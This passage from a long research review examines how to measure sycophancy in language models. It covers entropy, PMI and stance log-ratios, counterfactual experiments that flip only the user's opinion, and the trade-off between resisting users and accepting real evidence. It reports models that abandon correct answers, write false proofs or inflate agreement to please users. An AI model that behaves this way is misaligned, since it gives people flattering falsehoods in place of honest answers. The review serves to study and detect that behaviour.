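Another comparison fits the assumption better, since entropy was lowest when the models had no instruction to resist the user and higher when they were told to be sceptical or not to agree automatically. On questions about common misconceptions, after seven follow-ups in which the user preferred a wrong answer, Claude Haiku's accuracy was about 71% with these instructions and 30% without them. On the academic questions, the instructions made little difference to any of the three models. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise in entropy to more complex answers, but answers could become more complex whether or not the model became less sycophantic.

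None of these comparisons tests the link reply by reply, because they average over groups that contain both sycophantic and independent replies. Suppose there are 100 replies to plain assertions and 100 to rationales:

| Condition | Sycophantic replies | Independent replies | Average entropy of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion | 20, averaging 2.0 bits | 80, averaging 2.5 bits | 2.4 bits |
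| Rationale | 80, averaging 3.0 bits | 20, averaging 3.5 bits | 3.1 bits |

Within each condition, sycophantic replies have lower entropy than the rest, as Liu and colleagues assumed, but the condition with more sycophancy has higher average entropy. Pooling all 200 replies also reverses the within-condition difference, with an average of 2.8 bits for sycophantic replies and 2.7 for the rest. A proper test would compare sycophantic replies with independent ones given under the same kind of pressure.

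Liu and colleagues told the models to be concise and not to repeat themselves, which may also have affected the measurements because it discourages the repetitive wording the researchers expected from a sycophant. The paper gives no formula for entropy or perplexity and doesn't name a scoring model, so it's unclear whether either measure took the user's messages into account.

### The model's own uncertainty

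Some studies relate sycophancy to a different kind of entropy. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), entropy measures a model's uncertainty about its answer to a question, so it is 0 when the model is completely certain, even if its wording varies. Models generally yielded to pushback more often when this entropy was above 0. The paper therefore counts yielding as pure sycophancy only when entropy is 0, and argues that the usual tests overstate sycophancy by including cases where the model was unsure to begin with.

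Lack of ability has a similar effect. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered competition problems so that they asked for proofs of false statements, and counted a reply as sycophantic if it offered such a proof. On problems that required a proof, GPT-5 did this 21.5% of the time when it could solve the original version and 47.7% when it couldn't. GPT-5 probably gave some of the false proofs because it failed to detect the error, rather than out of deference to the user.

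Question difficulty can confound any detector that uses the replying model's own probabilities. If hard questions make a model both less confident and more likely to accept a false premise, low confidence will predict sycophancy even though it only reflects difficulty. Because less confident text has higher surprisal, sycophantic replies would then have higher surprisal, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Petrov and colleagues tested confidence as a detector, and the results differed by model.

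### The missing test of PMI and conditional surprisal

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested PMI, or conditional surprisal by itself, against sycophancy labels. Sun and colleagues' baseline is the closest to a test of conditional surprisal. To compute PMI, they would also have needed to score each reply without the user's remark. For the feedback set, they had a neutral reply for comparison, but they scored both replies under the prompt with the remark.

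Adding the prompts to Jiang and colleagues' replies would make such a test too easy. Every user in the dataset states a preference that opposes the model's anchor, so every reply that agrees with the user is sycophantic by definition. A program that only checked for agreement would score close to 100%, and Jiang and colleagues withheld the prompt partly to rule out this shortcut. A fair test would need additional conversations in which the user already shares the model's view, so that agreement could also be harmless.

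Their reversal rates do allow a rough calculation for the verdict alone, using the replying model as the scoring model. Treating the rate as the same on every topic gives these surprisals, conditional on the user's stated preference:

| Model | Reversal rate | Surprisal of sycophantic verdict | Surprisal of independent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 55.7% | 0.84 bits | 1.17 bits |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 47.3% | 1.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
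| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.7% | 3.90 bits | 0.10 bits |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.24 bits | 0.08 bits |

The sycophantic verdict is more predictable than the independent one only if the model gives in to the user more than half the time. If the model usually keeps its own view, the independent verdict has the lower conditional surprisal. A detector that treats predictable verdicts as suspicious would therefore get worse as models became less sycophantic, unless its scoring model assigned sycophantic verdicts a higher probability than the replying model did.

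PMI avoids this problem if both passes include the question and only one includes the user's stated preference. Suppose Gemini 3 Flash gives the minority verdict in 2% of replies when the user states no preference, and in 5.3% when the user favors that verdict. The PMI of a sycophantic verdict is then log₂(5.3 / 2), or 1.4 bits, and the PMI of an independent verdict is slightly below 0. If another user states the model's usual view and this raises its probability from 98% to 99.5%, the PMI of that harmless agreement is only 0.02 bits, because the model would almost certainly have given the same verdict without the stated preference.

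For verdicts, then, high PMI is a more promising signal than low conditional surprisal. But it wouldn't prove that a particular reply was sycophantic, because in this example about 38% of the verdicts that sided with the user (2 out of every 5.3) would have occurred without the stated preference.

Whole replies are harder to score. An adviser who restates the user's preference before disagreeing with it could add tens of bits of PMI through the restatement alone, which would swamp a difference of one or two bits in the verdict. Scoring the verdict separately would help, but many replies to open-ended questions have no single verdict to score.

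## Experiments that change only the user's stated opinion

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a prompt and a whole reply mostly reflects how much of the prompt the reply repeats. Sycophancy concerns a much smaller part of the prompt, the user's opinion, so most researchers use a counterfactual test that changes only that opinion.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, argue that the definition of sycophancy requires experiments that change only the user's stated opinion. Calling a reply sycophantic means claiming that the same model, given the same facts, would have answered differently if the user had held another view. This causal claim involves a second reply that a single conversation doesn't contain.

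### The stance log-ratio

The test has a close mathematical link to PMI. Let q be a question and a an answer to it. Let s⁺ be a statement by the user in favour of that answer and s⁻ the opposite statement. The PMI between the answer and each statement, given the question, is

PMI(a; s⁺ | q) = log₂ p(a | q, s⁺) − log₂ p(a | q)

PMI(a; s⁻ | q) = log₂ p(a | q, s⁻) − log₂ p(a | q)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the term they share:

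PMI(a; s⁺ | q) − PMI(a; s⁻ | q) = log₂ [p(a | q, s⁺) / p(a | q, s⁻)]

The right-hand side is the stance log-ratio. It needs no estimate of p(a | q), so it avoids the baseline problem that makes ordinary PMI unreliable.

In the earlier example, a model gives an unusual verdict in 2% of replies when the user states no preference, 5.3% when the user favours that verdict and 0.5% when the user opposes it. The PMIs for the last two cases are 1.4 and −2 bits, so the stance log-ratio is 3.4 bits. The verdict is therefore about 11 times as likely when the user favours it as when the user opposes it.

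Bhalla and Gligorić's score is the same ratio with logarithms to base 10:

S = log₁₀ [(P(A | nudged towards A) + τ) / (P(A | nudged away from A) + τ)]

Here P is the share of prompts in a dataset on which the model gives answer A, and τ is one millionth, which prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the nudge makes no difference. A score of 0.3 means the model gives answer A twice as often when nudged towards it, and a score of 1 means it does so ten times as often. Because S compares shares across a dataset, it measures the model's overall behaviour rather than a single reply.

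The experiments covered Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Large 3, Gemma 3 4B and three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), using 500 prompts from each of three datasets. One contains Reddit posts by people asking whether they behaved badly, another asks which of two machine-written answers is better, and the third contains contested yes-or-no questions. The nudge is one added sentence, such as "It's certainly A" or "It's certainly not A". It varies across three strengths (maybe, probably, certainly) and four sentence types, and the model must reply with a single token.

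Averaging the published scores over the six models and four sentence types gives these results:

| Dataset | Maybe | Probably | Certainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit conflicts | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Which answer is better | 0.24 | 0.58 | 1.06 |
| Contested questions | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

On all three datasets, the models deferred more when the user said "probably" than when the user said "maybe". Bhalla and Gligorić conclude that sycophancy increases with the user's commitment, but moving from "probably" to "certainly" made a clear difference only when models were comparing two answers.

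Even there, one extreme value inflates the average. Mistral Large scored 5.97 when told to "consider that it's certainly A". A score that high is possible only if the model never chose A after the opposite nudge, and it implies that the model chose A about 93% of the time after this one. If it had chosen A once in 500 times after the opposite nudge, the score would have been about 2.7. Without the 5.97, the 1.06 in the table falls to 0.84, which is still an increase.

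The score also depends on which answer is labelled A. Suppose a model says yes to 90% of questions when nudged towards yes and 80% when nudged towards no. The score is log₁₀(90/80), or 0.05, if "yes" is A, and log₁₀(20/10), or 0.30, if "no" is A, although the behaviour is identical. Log-odds avoid this because they use the probabilities of both answers.

### Statements and questions

The form of the sentence mattered as well as its strength. When comparing answers, Llama scored 1.83 after "Consider that it's certainly A" but only 0.02 after "Isn't it certainly A?". On the contested questions, all three Claude models tended to answer against a user who phrased a confident opinion as a question. Haiku's score of −0.97 means it said yes about nine times as often when the user leaned towards no.

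In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) compared questions and statements more directly. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions without clear answers, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and turned each into ten statements. Some were bare claims, while others expressed a belief or a conviction, either as "I" or as "the user". Half of the statements affirmed the claim and half denied it. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all 440 prompts, and the last two also graded the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

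Replies to questions scored close to 0 for sycophancy. Replies to the other prompts scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points out of 15. Among the statements, convictions drew the most sycophancy and bare claims drew the least. Statements with "I believe" drew more than those with "the user believes".

The large gap between questions and statements comes partly from the scale itself, which measures excessive agreement and alignment with the user's preferences. Someone who asks which pasta is preferable has given the model no preference to align with. Comparing statements with each other is more informative because each one expresses a view. The SWAY results also suggest that form has some effect of its own, since "Isn't it certainly A?" contains an opinion but had little influence. However, the opposite version, "Isn't it certainly not A?", is hard even for people to interpret,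 so some of the weak effects may come from confusion.

Dubois and colleagues then tried converting users' statements into questions before the model answered. This reduced sycophancy more than an instruction not to be sycophantic did. It worked best when a separate model did the rewriting and passed on only the question, so the answering model never saw the user's opinion and couldn't defer to it. In the notation above, both p(a | q, s⁺) and p(a | q, s⁻) become p(a | q), so the stance log-ratio is 0. The method also discards any useful information in the opinion.

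In its plain-language summary, the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* advises users to ask whether something is true instead of saying they believe it. It cautions that the experiments used synthetic, single-message prompts.

### Answers that change under any rewording

Adding any sentence to a prompt can change the answer, so a test needs to separate the effect of the opinion from the effect of extra text. andrejfsantos (2025), in *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy*, did this for Mistral 7B, a small open model, on multiple-choice science questions:

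| Text added before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% |
| "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong option | 40.7% |
| "I think the answer is", left unfinished | 74.2% |
| An unrelated sentence containing a wrong option's label | 56.3% |
| The same sentence with a neutral word instead of the label | 68.3% |

Under the usual test, the whole 34-point drop would count as sycophancy. The unfinished sentence shows that about 1 point came from the added words alone. The unrelated sentences, one of which describes a shop called "Answer A", show that mentioning an option made the model more likely to choose it. After allowing for the disruption these sentences cause, andrejfsantos attributes 12 points to repetition and about 22 to sycophancy. This subtraction assumes that the effects add up, and the proportions could be quite different in a larger model.

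Repetition is a particular problem for PMI because a label that occurs in the prompt becomes more probable in the reply, even when nobody has endorsed it. An answer can therefore have a high PMI with the prompt without any deference to the user. Comparing opposite nudges, such as "It's certainly A" and "It's certainly not A", largely solves this because both mention A. The problem remains if the comparison is between a prompt with an opinion and one without.

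SycEval, a widely used sycophancy benchmark, reported that models gave way at different rates depending on when the user objected. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, traced most of the difference to whether the objection named a target answer. Moving the output-format instruction also changed how often models gave way, regardless of what the user said.

Researchers can paraphrase each prompt to check whether a result depends on its exact wording. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, using three extra paraphrases for each kind of pressure. The differences between kinds of pressure were 2.1 times as large as the differences between paraphrases of the same kind. This was enough to identify the two strongest kinds, but not to rank all the weaker ones. *SyPS* (2026) ran a smaller check, in which paraphrasing did not change the direction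 of the effects of requests for validation, emotional pressure or anti-sycophancy instructions.

### Questions on which the model is undecided

A model may also give a different answer simply because someone asks it twice. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, controlled for this by replaying conversations. Each replay contains a question, the model's earlier answer, one line from the user and a request to answer again. The control is the same conversation with the user's line deleted, and the effect of the line is

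effect = share that switch with the line − share that switch without it

The control matters because some models change their answers even without pressure. Claude Haiku 4.5 switched its answer in up to 26% of control replays on long arithmetic problems.

Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 replays with 11 frontier models. Their main set of questions was 240 short moral stories, each asking whether the narrator's action was wrong. Before applying any pressure, they put each story to the model 21 times to see how settled its view was. If p is the share of replies that gave one of the two verdicts, closeness to indecision is

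u = 1 − |2p − 1|

The value of u is 0 when all 21 replies agree and would be 1 for an even split. A story counted as near the model's boundary if u was at least 0.35, which requires four or more replies to differ from the majority.

A moderately confident opposing opinion had an effect 39.7 percentage points larger on stories near the boundary than on stories where all 21 replies had agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points near the boundary and 25.5 points over the whole set, though only ten stories were near the boundary.

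However, models gave unanimous verdicts on the large majority of stories, and the user's opinion still moved Sonnet 5 by 17.5 points on these. Unanimous stories contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most. Sycophancy is therefore much more likely on any given undecided question, but a benchmark without such questions would still detect a lot of it.

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* shows a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions. Averaged over seven models, the rate of yielding was 11 to 28 percentage points higher when a model's earlier answers had varied. When those answers were all the same, models still yielded 10% to 29% of the time, depending on the subject.

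Some of the concentration near the boundary follows from the arithmetic of probability. Suppose an opposing opinion always lowers the natural log-odds of the model's answer by 1. An answer with a probability of 50% falls to 27%, a drop of 23 points, while one with a probability of 99% falls to 97.3%, a drop of less than 2. The opinion has the same weight in both cases, so a larger effect in percentage points doesn't show that the model defers more on questions that are difficult for it.

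Huang and Zhang also found that the stance log-ratio covers only one kind of sycophancy. They compared lines that state the opposite verdict with lines that challenge the answer without proposing another, as when a user told GPT-4 that its answer about rice didn't seem right. A bare challenge favours no particular answer, so there's no opposite opinion to form a ratio with. The models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. GPT-5-mini moved 38.1 points when the user stated an opposing opinion and 4.7 when the user gently questioned its answer, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 13.1 and 21.7 points respectively.

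Switching can also improve an answer. On arithmetic problems, pressure prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 to redo the calculation. Under four of the six polite kinds of pressure, the share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and most of those replies reached the right answer. Haiku 4.5 often switched without showing its working, and it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones when the user expressed an opinion. A single switching rate would not distinguish these behaviours. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) avoids this problem by testing correct and incorrect opinions separately and counting corrections apart from capitulations.

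### When the user's opinion is evidence

The main objection to the counterfactual test is that a user's opinion can be a good reason to change an answer. If someone who took part in a negotiation says they expect it to succeed, a sensible forecaster will raise their estimate of its chances. The model's answer should then depend on the user's opinion, so a positive stance log-ratio isn't a fault.

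Bhalla and Gligorić reply that their nudges contain no facts or arguments, only a degree of certainty. This reply is reasonable when a stranger comments on somebody else's Reddit post, but weaker in general, because a well-informed person's confidence is evidence even when they don't explain it.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to measure how much of a shift the information in an opinion could justify. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome under three conditions. In the neutral condition, the model sees the situation and one piece of evidence. In the third-party condition, the prompt adds that a named person believes the outcome will occur. In the user condition, the prompt attributes that belief to the user instead, with "I believe". If the model treats the opinion only as information and has no reason to think the user is better informed than the named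 person, its answers in the last two conditions should match.

They measure the difference as a change in log-odds:

user effect = ln [p_user / (1 − p_user)] − ln [p_third / (1 − p_third)]

For example, if the model says 60% in the third-party condition and 70% in the user condition, the effect is 0.85 − 0.41, or 0.44. Atwell and colleagues tested six models on predicting how conversations would end, judging the morality of actions and judging whether behaviour would be acceptable in a given country:

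| Model | Neutral to third party | Third party to user | Neutral to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

(The first two columns don't add up exactly to the third for every model.)

The user effect was positive and statistically significant for all six models. It would raise a starting figure of 60% to about 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and to 83% for the smallest Llama. The third-party control makes the biggest difference for GPT-4o-mini. Without it, the test would have attributed the full 0.40 to the user, but 0.32 of that appeared no matter who held the opinion.

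The individual figures depend on how researchers collect the answers. When Atwell and colleagues averaged five sampled answers per question instead of taking one, the smallest Llama model's user effect fell from 1.16 to 0.35.

The control can also lead to overestimating or underestimating sycophancy. A user describing their own negotiation probably knows more about it than a named stranger, so part of the user effect may be justified. But a user who quotes only one person's view may be hinting at their own. The third-party answer would then include some sycophancy, which the subtraction would remove from the estimate.

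Atwell and colleagues also measure whether the final probability is consistent with the model's other beliefs. They ask the model for the probability of outcome X before the evidence E, and for the probability of E with and without X. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability the model ought to report:

P*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) P(not X)]

Bayesian error is the typical distance (the root mean square over all cases) between the probability the model reports and the one Bayes' rule gives from its other estimates. Suppose the model gives X a probability of 50%, and E a probability of 60% if X is true and 30% if it isn't. After learning E, it should give X a probability of 67%. If it reports 75% in the neutral condition and 85% once the user agrees, its error grows from 8 points to 18. If it reports 55% and then 65%, its error shrinks from 12 points to 2, although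 it has deferred just as much.

Sycophancy increased the error where models had already overreacted to the evidence and usually reduced it where they had underreacted, so the overall changes were mixed. The increase is true by definition, because raising an estimate that is already too high makes it worse. The calculation also leaves the user's opinion out of P*, which treats that opinion as no evidence. The third-party comparison is therefore the better answer to the objection.

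Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, approach the problem by choosing claims about the world on which a user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't. They also discard prompts that introduce new evidence. For each of 349 claims, they generate 32 prompts ranging from sceptical to convinced, and two other models judge how much belief each prompt and each reply expresses. They then fit a line for each claim:

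log-odds of belief in the reply = α + β × log-odds of belief in the prompt

The score is the average β multiplied by 100. It works on ordinary written replies, so it registers when a reply becomes slightly more encouraging without changing its verdict.

Among leading models in August 2026, scores ranged from +1 for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. If a user moves from undecided to 90% sure, a score of +28 means the model's expressed belief moves from 50% to about 65%. When users assigned a task that assumed the claim was true instead of discussing it, Fable 5's score rose to +19 and GLM-5.2's to +70.

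The rankings are more reliable than the scores. Two models wrote the conversational prompts, and every tested model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts from one than on prompts from the other. That is a large difference, since the leading models' scores span 27 points.

### Resisting users and responding to evidence

If sycophancy is an excessive response to weak evidence, suppressing it might also suppress responses to good evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), using two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra). They took factual multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly, added a claim for a plausible wrong option, and varied who made the claim.

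Models followed the user more often than they followed a neutral third party, but they followed apparently credible sources, such as experts, far more often than either. They followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same influence in both cases, which suggests that seeking approval played little role. This is evidence against the idea that models internally have the correct answer but give a different one to please the user, at least on factual questions with a stated score for correctness.

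The researchers then added questions that the models got wrong, with a user or source supporting the right answer. Across all the questions, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time, which makes Opus 5 much less sycophantic by the usual measure. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates rose to 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 deferred more to users, but it was also better at telling a user's hunch from an authoritative source, since its rates differed by 20 points and Opus 5's by only 6.

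Attempts to reduce sycophancy also made models defer less to trustworthy sources. Shapira and colleagues tried instructions that warned models only about deferring to users, and they also adjusted the internal activity of two small open models during the reply. The reductions in the two kinds of deference were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

To find out whether the two behaviours share a mechanism, the researchers identified 1,000 weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that supported sycophancy in each of the open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic, even with new questions and new kinds of pressure, and did about as well as before on general tests. But they accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources when their first answer was wrong. When the researchers repeated the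 search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights matched the original set. Repeating the original search with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours share only part of their mechanism.

Other studies found the same trade-off. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), methods that made models resist unsupported pressure often made them less willing to revise an answer in response to feedback with real evidence. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) compared six methods on three datasets and found that each increased resistance but reduced openness to correction. The trade-off was most severe on questions where the model could not independently check the answer.

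There is some evidence that a model can avoid the trade-off when it can judge the evidence itself. Bhalla and Gligorić had models consider what they would say if the user had suggested the opposite, which brought S close to 0 for most of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to written arguments in a test on 100 contested questions, though they didn't run this test on the other models. A model can assess an argument on its merits, but it has to take an expert's bare claim largely on trust.

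Low sensitivity to the user's opinion is therefore not enough to show that a model gives good advice. Botas and colleagues warn that an unreasonably rigid model would do well on their test. The yes-man that approves every plan would also score 0 if it approved even when the user had doubts, although its approval carries no information. A fair evaluation has to measure how a model responds to both unsupported opinions and evidence.

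### Repeated queries and the single logged reply

Counterfactual tests take much more compute than scoring a reply that already exists. Botas and colleagues collected about 201,000 replies, and SWAY's design implies roughly 216,000 single-token replies. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* needed 50 to 100 samples per question just to measure the model's uncertainty before the user objected. Conditional surprisal takes one pass over a finished reply, and PMI takes two.

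A few reruns aren't enough to test a single question. Suppose a model approves of a plan in 60% of replies when the user likes it and 40% when the user doesn't. With 30 replies per condition, as in the stance-reversal data, the 95% margin of error on the 20-point difference is about 25 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 740 replies per condition. Researchers avoid needing so many replies per question by pooling hundreds of questions, which gives a reliable figure for the model but is little help in judging any one conversation. When a model's token probabilities are available and the answer is a single word, two passes, one per condition, are enough to compute the stance log-ratio without sampling, but few real replies are that short.

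To rerun a conversation, an auditor with one logged reply also needs access to the same version of the model and must be able to reverse the user's opinion without changing the facts. This can be hard if the opinion is spread over several messages or if the user only implied it by asking for feedback on their own work. Even perfect reruns would show only how often the model's replies change with the opinion, not whether this particular reply depended on it.

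An auditor could instead keep the logged reply and have a scoring model compute its probability twice, once with the original prompt and once with the user's opinion reversed. This gives the stance log-ratio of the whole reply without generating new replies. None of these studies tried it, and, as with ordinary PMI, words that merely acknowledge the user's opinion could affect the ratio much more than the verdict does.

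## Useful replies that add little and flattering replies that add much

Even a perfect measure of how much a reply adds to its prompt would make two kinds of mistake as a sycophancy detector. It would flag useful replies that add little, such as summaries, and miss sycophantic replies that add a lot, such as a detailed argument for the user's mistaken claim.

### Replies that should add little

People often want a chatbot to add as little as possible. Someone who asks for a proofread wants the same letter back with the mistakes fixed. Suppose the letter has 500 tokens and the chatbot changes six of them. If each copied token has a surprisal of 0.05 bits and each changed token has 5 bits, the reply has about 55 bits, or 0.11 per token. The café echo, which added nothing, had 0.75 bits per token. A threshold that flags the echo will therefore also flag the proofread, even though the user wanted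 those six changes.

A translation can also be useful despite having low information gain. Every claim in a translation is already in the prompt, so a scoring model that knows both languages can predict much of the wording. But a user who can't read the original learns all of its content from the translation.

Confirming a correct belief can also be valuable. Suppose a nurse is 90% sure of a dose and asks someone to check it. The checker says "Yes" to 95% of correct doses and 5% of wrong ones. A "Yes" has a surprisal of only 0.22 bits, but it cuts the chance that the dose is wrong from 10% to 0.6%.

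Some replies give the user information about the listener instead of the subject. If a client describes a family argument and the counsellor says "You felt that your sister left you out", the client learns nothing new about the sister but does learn whether the counsellor has understood, because a counsellor who had misheard would have said something else. A chatbot that acknowledges an instruction before carrying it out also shows the user whether it has understood. But a restatement can easily turn into an endorsement. "Your sister left you out" takes the client's side, but it is nearly as predictable as the counsellor's version.

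### Summaries and what the reader already knows

A faithful summary has low conditional surprisal because everything in it should come from the document in the prompt. A detail that isn't in the document is probably an error, and it makes the summary less predictable. A detector that flags low surprisal would therefore be more likely to flag an accurate summary than one with an invented clause.

Work on summarisation scores information differently. *An information theoretic model for summarization, and some basic results* (2019) compares summarising to compressing data, but adds that a summary has to reflect how important information is and not only how likely it is. Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, treats a text as a probability distribution over "semantic units", or atomic pieces of information. Let S, D and K be the distributions for the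 summary, the document and the reader's existing knowledge. Leaving out a constant, the three main quantities are

redundancy = −H(S)

relevance = Σ S(ω) log₂ D(ω)

informativeness = −Σ S(ω) log₂ K(ω)

where H is entropy and the sums run over all semantic units ω. Relevance is high when the summary would not surprise someone who expected the contents of the document. Informativeness is high when it would surprise someone who knew only what the reader knows. Peyrard combines them as

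score = −redundancy + α × relevance + β × informativeness

with α and β setting the weights. Surprise relative to the document counts against a summary, while surprise relative to the reader's knowledge counts in its favour. Conditional surprisal measures only the surprise relative to the document, and the sycophancy hypothesis treats it as a good sign.

For example, suppose half of a café lease concerns the rent, a quarter its length and a quarter the penalty for leaving early. The user expects these shares to be 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8. A one-line summary about the penalty has a surprise of 2 bits relative to the lease and 3 bits relative to the user's knowledge, so it gains 1 bit if the two surprises are weighted equally. A line about the rent has a surprise of 1 bit relative to both, so it gains nothing. If the user had already studied the lease, K would equal D, and no line would gain anything.

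Peyrard tested the formulas on summaries from two competitions, each with more than 50 systems, using words as the semantic units. For ordinary summaries, the rank correlation with human content scores was 0.21 for relevance, 0.09 for informativeness and 0.29 for the combined score, compared with 0.23 for the best older method. When readers had already seen ten documents, the combined score had a much smaller lead, with a correlation of 0.211 compared with 0.205.

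This only modestly supports measuring informativeness relative to the reader. In the test on ordinary summaries, Peyrard had no data about readers and treated every word in the source as equally familiar. Any summary that uses only the source's words therefore gets the same informativeness score. Someone auditing a chatbot would have the same problem, since a prompt rarely shows how much of a document the user has read or understood.

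### Proofs and readers with limited ability

Mathematics shows why the reader's ability matters as well as their knowledge. Suppose a user asks whether 8,051 is prime, and the chatbot replies that it isn't, because it equals 83 × 97. The answer follows from the question, so a reader with unlimited computing power would already have known it. In the earlier formula I(T; R | X), the prompt X determines the fact T, so the result is 0 bits for every possible adviser, and the correct factors get the same score as a yes-man's agreement. A proof also adds nothing for an ideal reasoner, because its conclusion follows from the axioms, but real people learn a great deal from it.

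Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, solve this problem by limiting the reader. They specify a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. Let f[r](t) be the probability that rule f gives to the fact t after the reply r, and f[∅](t) the probability it gives without the reply. Then

H_V(T) = lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](t) for any f in V

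H_V(T | R) = lowest average of −log₂ f[r](t) for any f in V

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

The last quantity, the V-information, measures how much the reply improves the best predictions this reader can make. It equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible rule.

The paper's main example is an intercepted message in code. The coded message has as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the decoded one, because unlimited computation could decode it. For a human reader, its V-information is close to 0 until someone decodes it. Processing a message can never increase its mutual information, but it can increase its V-information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. Proofs and translations are useful for the same reason.

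For chatbots, the relevant version is what a reply adds for this reader beyond the prompt, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls usable conditional information:

I_V(R → T | X) = H_V(T | X) − H_V(T | X, R)

If half of the numbers that users ask about are prime and the reader can't tell which, the first term is 1 bit. A reply that the reader can check reduces the second term to 0, so it provides 1 bit. The reader can easily check the factors of 8,051 because multiplying 83 by 97 is much easier than finding them.

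V-information also gives sensible results when a chatbot writes a convincing proof of whatever the user believes, true or false. If the reader can find the flaws in false proofs, a flawless proof is good evidence. If the reader can't find them, the best rule is to ignore the chatbot's proofs, which then have a V-information of 0 for that reader.

That result is an average for a reader who has learned how far to trust the chatbot, and the value for a single reply can be negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a pointwise version for individual cases, which is negative when the reader would have predicted better without the input. If lavish praise lowers the probability that a user gives to the truth from 50% to 20%, its pointwise V-information is log₂(0.2 / 0.5), or about −1.3 bits, although its Bayesian surprise is still positive.

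This measure comes closer than surprisal to what users want from an adviser, but it is much harder to compute, because one has to choose V, collect cases where the truth is known, and fit prediction rules to them. Xu and colleagues prove that reliable estimates are possible from a limited sample if V isn't too complex. They tested the measure on problems such as reconstructing gene networks, so its value for detecting sycophancy is still a conjecture.

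### Copied style and copied opinions

Ordinary conversation contains a lot of copying that has nothing to do with agreement. People tend to adopt each other's vocabulary and sentence length, which linguists call convergence. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, measured how much language models do this. They took English conversations from film scripts, radio interviews and a collection of everyday dialogues, and had 16 versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 write one speaker's part from the sixth turn onwards. They compared each reply with the human speaker's original reply and with a random line from the same collection.

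They measured similarity in length, use of function words such as pronouns, repetition of names, and reuse of words in general. For length, the formula was

similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the lengths of the two turns, so a 30-word reply to a 20-word message scores 0.8.

The 16 models and three collections gave 48 comparisons for each feature. In 41 of these, the models' replies reused more of the previous speaker's words than random lines did. In 38, they also reused significantly more than the original human replies did. The models matched the previous turn's length more closely than humans did in 30 comparisons, but repeated more names than humans did in only 17.

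A detector based on word overlap would therefore score many models worse than a human who expressed the same opinion. Copying also depends on the setting, and in the radio interviews models often reused fewer words than the humans did.

Blevins and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions generally converged less on the other speaker's style than versions without that training, although they repeated names more often. They suggest that this training encourages models to introduce new information. If copied wording were a good sign of sycophancy, one might have expected the trained models to converge more, because the later stages of training reward replies that people like. The study measured style and didn't record whether replies agreed with the other speaker, so it can't settle how closely copying and agreement are related. But a reply can copy most of the user's words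 and still reject their opinion, as in "Opening a café with four months' savings is a bad plan."

### Arguments for the user's mistake

The opposite error is to miss a sycophantic reply because it contains plenty of new material. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, provide good examples. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń tested four small reasoning models on multiple-choice science questions. In each conversation, the user first talked about the topic, often with a personal stake in it, then asked the question and suggested a wrong answer. The researchers used only questions that the model usually got right when nobody suggested an answer.

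They wanted to know which sentences in the reasoning caused the model to give in. For each sentence, they generated 20 continuations from just before it and 20 from just after it. The sentence's importance is

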